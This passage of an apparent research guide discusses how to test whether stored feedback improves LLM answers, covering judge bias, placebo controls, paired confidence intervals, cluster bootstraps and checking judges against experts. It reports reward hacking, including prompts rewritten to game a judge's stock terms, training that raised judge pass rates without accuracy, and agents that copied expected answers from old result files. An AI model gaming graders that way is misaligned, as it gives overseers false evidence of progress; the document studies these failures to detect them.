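With GPT-3.5, the scores from the judge in the loop rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. The separate copy's scores stayed close to the human scores. The gap was wider when author and judge shared three earlier rounds than when they shared one, and it was not statistically significant when they saw different numbers of rounds. Grammar was the only item on which both the judge and the human graders saw steady improvement. The effect was weaker with GPT-4, and its human scores were rising by the end.

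The history shared by author and judge is a more likely cause than shared blind spots. Pan and colleagues suggest that the essays drifted towards text that exploited those blind spots, but the separate copy had them too and didn't overrate the essays. A judge whose context shows the author following its advice may be biased towards rating the essay as better.

This suggests that an easy remedy is to grade each answer with a fresh judge that sees no earlier drafts or critiques. This would be a sensible addition to Gallego's experiment with notes files, which used one judge throughout.

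No one appears to have directly repeated the essay experiment on current models. Kim (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, ran a similar loop with a newer model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The model converted pictures of tables into web-page code, judged the result and revised it seven times. A program then scored every version from 0 to 1 by comparing it with the correct table.

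On 476 financial tables, average quality fell from 0.792 to 0.772; 42% of the tables got worse and 24% got better. On 272 tables from other documents, the average barely changed. In a comparison on 99 tables, quality fell by the same amount when the model received only a general instruction to improve, so the critiques did not cause the decline. The repeated rewriting itself seems to have damaged tables that were already good.

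The judge was little help in choosing which version to keep. Depending on the dataset, it gave both versions the same score in 37.5% to 49.1% of the pairs where the versions differed. Keeping the highest-scoring version, or the earliest in a tie, gave worse results than always keeping the first version on the financial tables and slightly better results on the others. Telling the model to preserve the table's structure made severe damage less common but didn't improve the average. Kim found that the judge missed a loss of quality, which is a different problem from a model learning to get high scores from the judge.

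Wahi describes a clearer case of drift in models released in 2026. A judge was checking whether explanations of faults in contracts matched those of human reviewers, and it favoured explanations that used certain stock terms. The system that rewrote the prompts then added an instruction to wrap every explanation in those terms. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model got no better at finding faults. A lesson in a feedback store, such as "Mention the confidence interval", could easily have the same effect unless the judge also checks the interval.

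Training can strengthen this kind of drift. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) trained a small model with rewards from a judge that had no reference answers. On school mathematics problems, the share of answers the judge passed rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while true accuracy stayed at about 20%. When the reward was based on correct answers instead, accuracy rose by about 3 points and the judge's overestimate of accuracy didn't grow. This experiment changed the model's weights, so it can't show how strongly feedback in a prompt would affect a model.

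### Hidden data and planted test cases

A fresh judge can still have weaknesses that a model learns to exploit. Wahi therefore uses one model to diagnose failures, another to draft a change to the prompt, and a third to review the draft. None of these models can apply the change. A program first checks it for problems such as too many new examples, and the reviewer can't overrule a rejection.

The system then runs the tests again and reverses any change that lowers the pass rate. Over about 50 rounds, these safeguards stopped or reversed 13 changes. The reviewer had approved at least six of them, including one that cut a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. A feedback store could test new lessons the same way, by trying each one on a few tasks before keeping it.

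Hidden data helps show whether such a change works beyond the cases that inspired it. The models receive failures from one part of the test set, while the other part stays hidden and is used only to compute a pass rate. In the largest test, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 visible cases and 10.5 points on the 19 hidden ones. That is encouraging, but the gain on the hidden set amounts to only two cases. Most of the other hidden sets had four to eight cases, too few to detect anything except a serious failure.

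Planted cases can expose a model that has found the answers. One of Wahi's contract tests mistakenly required models to report an ordinary full stop as a serious legal violation. Agents passed all 47 cases, including this one, which showed that something was wrong. They had opened old result files and copied the expected answers. Without access to any files, the same system scored 68.1%.

The system now deliberately includes impossible cases. For the drug trials, one planted question could have an absurd reference answer, such as 417 heart attacks prevented per 1,000 patients. A model that gave this figure would almost certainly have had access to the answer key. The method fails if the model detects the planted question and avoids it.

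Planted answers can test the judge as well. Lin's blank sheets and official answers are simple examples. A harder test for the drug-trial judge would be an answer that appears to satisfy the rubric but contains an invented confidence interval. If the judge passes that answer, the rubric needs to require the correct interval, or a program needs to calculate it.

Another test, for judges that compare two answers, is to swap the order of the answers and check whether the verdict stays the same. This requires no labels. Jwa, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *Becoming Experienced Judges*, used this test to decide when a judge should update its own stored advice. On one benchmark, updating after every case lowered the share of pairs that GPT-4.1 judged correctly in both orders from 74.7% to 72.7%. Updating only after inconsistent verdicts raised it to 80.8%.

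Consistent verdicts can still be wrong, however. On the other benchmark, GPT-4.1 without stored advice gave the same verdict in both orders for 80.1% of pairs but was right in both for only 52.9%. It was therefore wrong in both orders on 27% of pairs, and the swap test would have missed these errors.

### When the safeguards themselves fail

Mechanical checks can also go wrong. In an early version of Wahi's system, one change replaced a judge's whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge stopped returning scores, and the software silently recorded a 3 out of 5 each time. These default scores happened to be closer to the human average than the judge's real ones had been, so the system selected the broken prompt as an improvement. When a judge returns no score, the software should record the grade as missing so that default scores don't build up in the store as if they were real grades.

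Reference answers can be wrong too. In one system, a bug in the software that loaded human reviews labeled some bad contracts as acceptable. A model correctly reported that one of these contracts lacked required tax clauses, but the judge counted the report as an error. The system then deleted the tax rules from the model's prompt to match the faulty label. Even a strong judge would have made the same mistake if given that reference answer, which is a reason to have a person check some of the cases where a capable model and the reference disagree.

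The harm a grading error does also depends on how the system uses the grade. In *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents*, Asgari, Kiciman and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 design its own judges for customer-service and app-based tasks. The judges could inspect the final state of the database or app, and their instructions stayed fixed during the tests. If an attempt failed, the agent tried again, and the second attempt replaced the first only if it passed or scored clearly higher.

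The agent's success rate was 6.0 percentage points higher than a plain agent's (95% confidence interval −0.3 to 12.3). In a separate set of runs, removing the second attempt lowered its success rate by 7.8 points. The judges were extremely strict. On airline tasks, they passed only 6% of the agent's work, although about two-thirds of it was correct. This was mostly harmless for retries, because the agent kept its first attempt unless the second looked much better. But in a feedback store, the same judges would label most of the correct work as mistakes.

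Asgari and colleagues also used ten expert-graded tasks per setting to adjust the judges. The adjusted judges were less strict but wrongly passed 13% to 53% of failed attempts, depending on the setting. The agent's success rate rose by another 2.0 points. Most of that gain came from the app-based tasks, where the expert grades had not changed the judges, so it probably reflects differences between runs. Ten grades per setting were enough to reveal that some judges were unreliable, but there is little evidence that the adjustments made them reliable.

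## Testing whether the feedback improved the answers

Even if the judge is perfect, answers written with feedback may score higher for reasons other than the feedback itself. A prompt with feedback is usually longer, shows the answer format more often, and may come with an extra attempt. A fair test compares several prompts that each add one element, while keeping everything else the same.

### Seven prompts

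This table uses the same notation as the feedback record. Every prompt ends with the same new question, and the criteria always come from earlier tasks.

| Prompt | Contents | Compare with | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | New question only | | |
| Correct examples | q, a* | No examples | The value of seeing good answers |
| Wrong answers added | q, a, a* | Correct examples | The value of seeing mistakes |
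| Critiques added | q, a, c, a* | Wrong answers added | The value of explaining the mistakes |
| Full feedback | q, a, R, c, a* | Critiques added | What criteria add to everything else |
| Criteria alone | R | No examples | What criteria do without examples |
| Placebo critiques | q, a, a* and a critique of an unrelated task | Critiques added | The value of what the critiques say, apart from their length and format |

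Criteria may help more when added alone than when added last, because the critiques already contain some of the same advice. If criteria alone do as well as full feedback, the other ingredients aren't worth their space in the prompt.

The placebo is an unrelated critique of the same length as the real one. In the heart-drug record, for example, a critique of a film review that summarised the plot without discussing the acting could replace the critique about relative risk. The replacement can't be about another drug trial, because it might teach the same lesson about absolute effects.

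A placebo can change the conclusion about whether feedback helped. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation*, had two small Qwen models write tests to expose faulty programs. Over three rounds, the models saw which of their earlier tests had caught which faults. This feedback lowered the share of faults caught by 6.1 percentage points for one model and raised it by 2.7 for the other, compared with independent attempts. But a placebo that randomly reassigned the faults to tests had almost the same effects, −6.2 and +3.2 points. Without the placebo, the feedback would have seemed to help the second model. The placebo still showed how many faults the tests had caught, so the experiment can't rule out a benefit from that count.

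In other settings, the content clearly matters. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) replaced an agent's saved notes with equally long notes from a different task, which lowered the agent's success rate by 11.5 points. Erasing the notes lowered it by 14.1 points, so most of their value came from their content. However, these notes were about the task the agent was still doing, so they should matter more than feedback on an earlier task.

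Beating a placebo is not enough either. İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, gave small code models four more attempts at 290 problems that they had failed eight times:

| What the model received | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Nothing (fresh attempts) | 26 |
| Its failed program | 8 |
| Its failed program and generic bullet points | 11 |
| Its failed program and facts from running it | 26 |

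With the facts, the model solved 15 more problems than with the bullet-point placebo, but only as many as with fresh attempts. The facts seem to have offset the harm of showing the model the failed program. In *Form, Not Content?* (2026), İşcan therefore requires feedback to beat both a baseline without feedback and a placebo of the same form. For stored feedback, the most useful baseline is a set of correct examples.

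The placebo may also do harm, which would make the real critiques look better than they are. Comparing it with the prompt that has wrong answers and no critiques checks for this. *VibeMemBench* (2026) put a passage about dumplings, the weather and a sleeping cat in the prompts of three coding models. Their scores fell by 0.7 to 3.4 points, which could be chance. The passage was not matched in length to the real records, and a model can easily ignore text so unrelated to coding, so a placebo that looks like a real critique is a stricter control.

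### Keeping everything else equal

The test tasks must not already be in the store. If the heart-drug question appeared again, the model could copy its reference answer, and a second question about the same trial would be nearly as easy. The simplest precaution is to divide the trials into two groups at the start, build every stored record from one group and test on the other.

The store should also stay fixed during the test. *Learning to Learn from Multimodal Experience* (2026) builds each memory from training tasks, then tests it on separate ones without further updates. It also gives all memory methods the same limit on retrieved text. In *SkillBuffBench* (2026), each run in the main results starts with a new session, an empty working folder and a separate memory, and nothing carries over to the next run. If a test must let the store grow, a rising score doesn't prove learning, because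 the later tasks may be easier. Asawa and colleagues avoid this problem by also running each system without experience, and they average over five runs that may use different task orders.

The prompts being compared need to be similar in length because extra text can affect an answer regardless of its content. In *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), a study of agents that repeat failed actions, lengthening the neutral comparison text to match the failure message reduced the estimated effect of the message's meaning from 2.84 to 2.43, or by about 14%. Wu and colleagues' main prompts were close in length, averaging 3,312 tokens for five correct examples and 3,472 for static CritICL. Their prompt without examples had only 312 tokens, so comparisons with it also include the effect of length. When feedback makes a prompt longer, the most practical control is to add correct examples to the comparison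 prompt until the lengths match, as Alazraki and colleagues did.

The number of attempts matters just as much. In another part of their study, Liang and colleagues had a program add six altered tests to each model's own three, then select the best three. This raised the share of faults caught by about 2 points. But when the model wrote the six extra tests itself, the share was another 10.9 points higher for one model and 6.0 for the other. The altered tests had looked useful only because the baseline had fewer tests to choose from. *Continual Learning Exam* has a similar problem, since its feedback always comes with a second submission.

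The final grader must differ from the one that wrote the feedback, or the test may only measure how well the model learned that grader's preferences. Liang and colleagues used one accepted program to determine the correct output for each test. With that program as the only grader, the share of faults caught rose by 11.6 and 12.6 points with the altered tests. The gains shrank to 2.1 and 2.2 points when other accepted programs checked the same tests, so more than four-fifths of the apparent improvement came from relying on one grader.

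A model from another family is a reasonable choice to give the final grades, with people grading a sample. Neither the model nor the people should know which prompt produced an answer, so it helps to remove phrases that would reveal it, such as "following the earlier critique".

### A worked example

Suppose a model answers 200 new drug-trial questions twice, once with correct examples in the prompt and once with full feedback. An independent judge scores each answer from 0 to 1. The mean score is 0.60 with correct examples and 0.64 with full feedback, a gain of 0.04.

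To find the uncertainty, subtract the two scores for each question and calculate the standard deviation of the 200 differences. If it is 0.25, the standard error of the gain is

0.25 / √200 ≈ 0.018,

and the 95% confidence interval is 0.04 ± 1.96 × 0.018, or about 0.005 to 0.075. Using the differences matters because some questions are hard with either prompt. If the individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.30 and the analysis treated the two sets of answers as unrelated, the interval would be about −0.02 to 0.10.

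The judge probably prefers the answers written with full feedback, although the true gain could be tiny. This comparison can't show which addition helped, because full feedback adds wrong answers, critiques and criteria at once. The result is also less convincing if it is the best of several comparisons. A standard correction for five comparisons requires a p-value below 0.01, and this one is about 0.024. The researchers should therefore choose the main comparison before seeing any results.

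Now suppose experts grade both answers to 50 of the questions, without knowing which prompt produced which, and find a gain of 0.01. If the differences in grades between the paired answers also have a standard deviation of 0.25, the interval is about −0.06 to 0.08.

The experts' interval includes both zero and the judge's estimate of 0.04, so their results neither confirm the gain nor rule it out. The gap between 0.04 and 0.01 could easily be chance, so it doesn't show in-context reward hacking. A better test for that would compare the judge's gain and the experts' gain on the same 50 questions.

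The number of expert-graded tasks needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true gain δ is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25² / δ².

| True gain | Tasks needed |
|---|---|
| 0.04 | about 310 |
| 0.03 | about 550 |
| 0.02 | about 1,230 |
| 0.01 | about 4,900 |

Grading about 310 tasks should therefore be enough to tell whether the judge's estimate is right. If the experts' gain stayed at 0.01, the interval would run from about −0.02 to 0.038, just excluding 0.04. The experts would have to grade two answers for each of 260 more tasks, at least 110 of them new, because the test had only 200. Grading 150 tasks would narrow the interval to ±0.04, but would give only an even chance of detecting a true gain of 0.04. The researchers should also fix the number of tasks in advance, because stopping as soon as the interval excludes zero makes a false positive more likely.

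Showing that feedback makes no useful difference takes even more data. Researchers must choose the smallest gain that would matter, then show that the whole interval lies within that limit on either side of zero. Liang and colleagues set a limit of 2 points when they compared real feedback with placebo a second time, on 138 new tasks. The differences were 2.0 points (0.1 to 3.9) for one model and 0.3 points (−1.4 to 2.03) for the other. Both results were inconclusive because the intervals extended past 2 points, the second by only 0.03. In the drug-trial test, a limit of 0.02 would require about 600 tasks even if the observed gain were exactly zero.

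An easy way to check the whole procedure is to run the prompt with correct examples twice and compare the two sets of results. The true difference is zero, so a clear gain for either run would suggest a mistake in the method. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a test of this kind.

### Tasks that are not independent

The intervals above assume that each question provides separate evidence. But suppose the 200 questions come from 40 trials, with five questions about each. If feedback helps with one question about a trial, it may well help with the other four. With m questions per trial and a correlation of ρ between their differences, the standard error grows by a factor of

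√(1 + (m − 1)ρ).

With m = 5 and ρ = 0.3, the factor is about 1.5, and the interval for the judge's gain becomes −0.01 to 0.09. The interval would include zero for any correlation above about 0.08.

The correlation is rarely known, so the usual solution is a cluster bootstrap:

1. Draw 40 trials at random from the 40, allowing repeats.
2. For each trial drawn, keep all five questions and both answers to each.
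3. Calculate the mean gain.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the gains.

Tablan and colleagues used this method for their banking experiment. They resampled tasks, keeping all four attempts at each task together, and used the same resampled tasks for every condition. For Mistral Large, the gain over no memory was 3.9 points with verdicts (0.8 to 7.2) and 10.6 points with corrections (5.7 to 15.7). They treated the 97 tasks as independent, which seems reasonable because lessons from other tasks hardly helped in the first round.

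The correction can be large. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for this kind of analysis, cites evidence that standard errors can more than triple once they account for repeated answers to the same question. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small, so the true ones would be 1.7 to 2.5 times as large.

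Resampling tasks doesn't account for the choice of records, so the test should also use several sets of records and report how much the results vary between them.

### Checking the judge against experts

In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) compared grades from five rubric-based methods with expert grades. The simplest method puts the whole rubric in one prompt. Two others split the rubric up. One checks a list of required items one at a time, and the other divides broad criteria into smaller weighted ones. In the fourth method, a model rewrites the rubric, and in the fifth, software tunes the prompt on artificial examples.

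The table shows the average distance between GPT-4.1's grades and the experts', as a percentage of the grading scale. The researchers used weighted criteria for the first two tasks and item lists for the others.

| Task | Whole rubric | Split rubric | Rewritten rubric | Tuned prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School essays | 13.4 | 13.6 | 13.1 | 20.2 |
| Replies to harmful requests | 9.8 | 23.5 | 43.6 | 46.9 |
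| Biology answers | 12.0 | 14.4 | 12.9 | 12.2 |
| DNA ordering by agents | 3.8 | 8.6 | 13.3 | 18.8 |

The whole rubric was best or close to best on every task, so it is a sensible default, though smaller models sometimes did better with item lists. The report's main result, that the single-rubric method reduces error by 9 to 25 points, is weaker evidence for keeping the method simple. That comparison is between stronger and weaker models using the same rubric, so the reduction mostly reflects the choice of model. All five models were fairly old, and none was a reasoning model.

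A judge can have an acceptable average error even if it can't tell better answers from worse ones. On the DNA task, four different models had an error of exactly 18.8% with the tuned prompt. They may have given every answer the same grade, which would have made them unable to detect any improvement. A check against experts should therefore also measure whether the judge ranks answers in the same order as the experts do.

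Human graders can be less accurate than a model judge. On the school essays, three people without special training differed from the experts by about 16% on average, and GPT-4.1 was about 3 points closer. The people who check a judge should know the subject, and at least two should grade each answer to show how often experts disagree with each other.

The judge's errors matter most to a test of feedback when they differ between prompts. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested Gemini 3 Flash as a judge on 100 artificial chatbot conversations with known grades. It scored them 0.17 too high on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, but its ranking was close to the correct one (a correlation of 0.81). Equal leniency towards both prompts would cancel out when calculating a gain. But the judge also recognised only 14% of the responses that were too long. If feedback made answers longer,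 the judge might, for example, overrate those answers by 0.17 and the others by only 0.13, which would show a gain of 0.04 even if the answers were no better.

The expert sample therefore has to include answers from both prompts, and the report should give the judge's average error for each. Random errors matter less, because they average out over many tasks. A second judge is also worth using. When Rao and Callison-Burch compared the two best of three research systems, the difference was significant with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge (p = 0.003) but not with Gemini 3 Flash (p = 0.22).

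### Comparing results with published scores

HealthBench partly tests whether a model recognises what a good answer needs. General criteria in the prompt supply some of that knowledge, and in Yang and colleagues' experiment they more than doubled GPT-5's score for context awareness. Comparing that score with another model's published result would give GPT-5 credit for information the other model never received. A fair comparison would give both models the same records or give neither model any.

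Stored feedback can change what a measure means. The banking benchmark's reliability measure counts a task only if the agent solves it on all four attempts. An agent that fails once, learns from the correction and then succeeds three times gets no credit for that task. Mistral Large scored 3.1% on this measure whether it had no memory, stored verdicts or stored corrections, although corrections greatly raised its ordinary success rate. Tablan and colleagues warn that only their results without memory are comparable with published leaderboards. *SkillBuffBench* uses runs without memory for its main scores and reports runs with memory separately.

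*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends publishing the standard error of each score, along with the paired differences, their standard errors and the correlation between the scores. A report on stored feedback should also disclose:

- the full prompt for each condition, its length and how the system chose the records
- the source of the records, any overlap with the test tasks or their criteria, and whether the store changed during the test
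- the number of attempts and model calls per answer, and the cost of building the store
- who wrote the feedback, who gave the final grades and what each of them could see
- the main comparison and the smallest gain that would matter, with the date the researchers chose them
- the number of tasks, groups of related tasks, sets of records and repeat runs
- the judge's agreement with experts, separately for each prompt
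- the score of the same model on the same tasks with no feedback in the prompt
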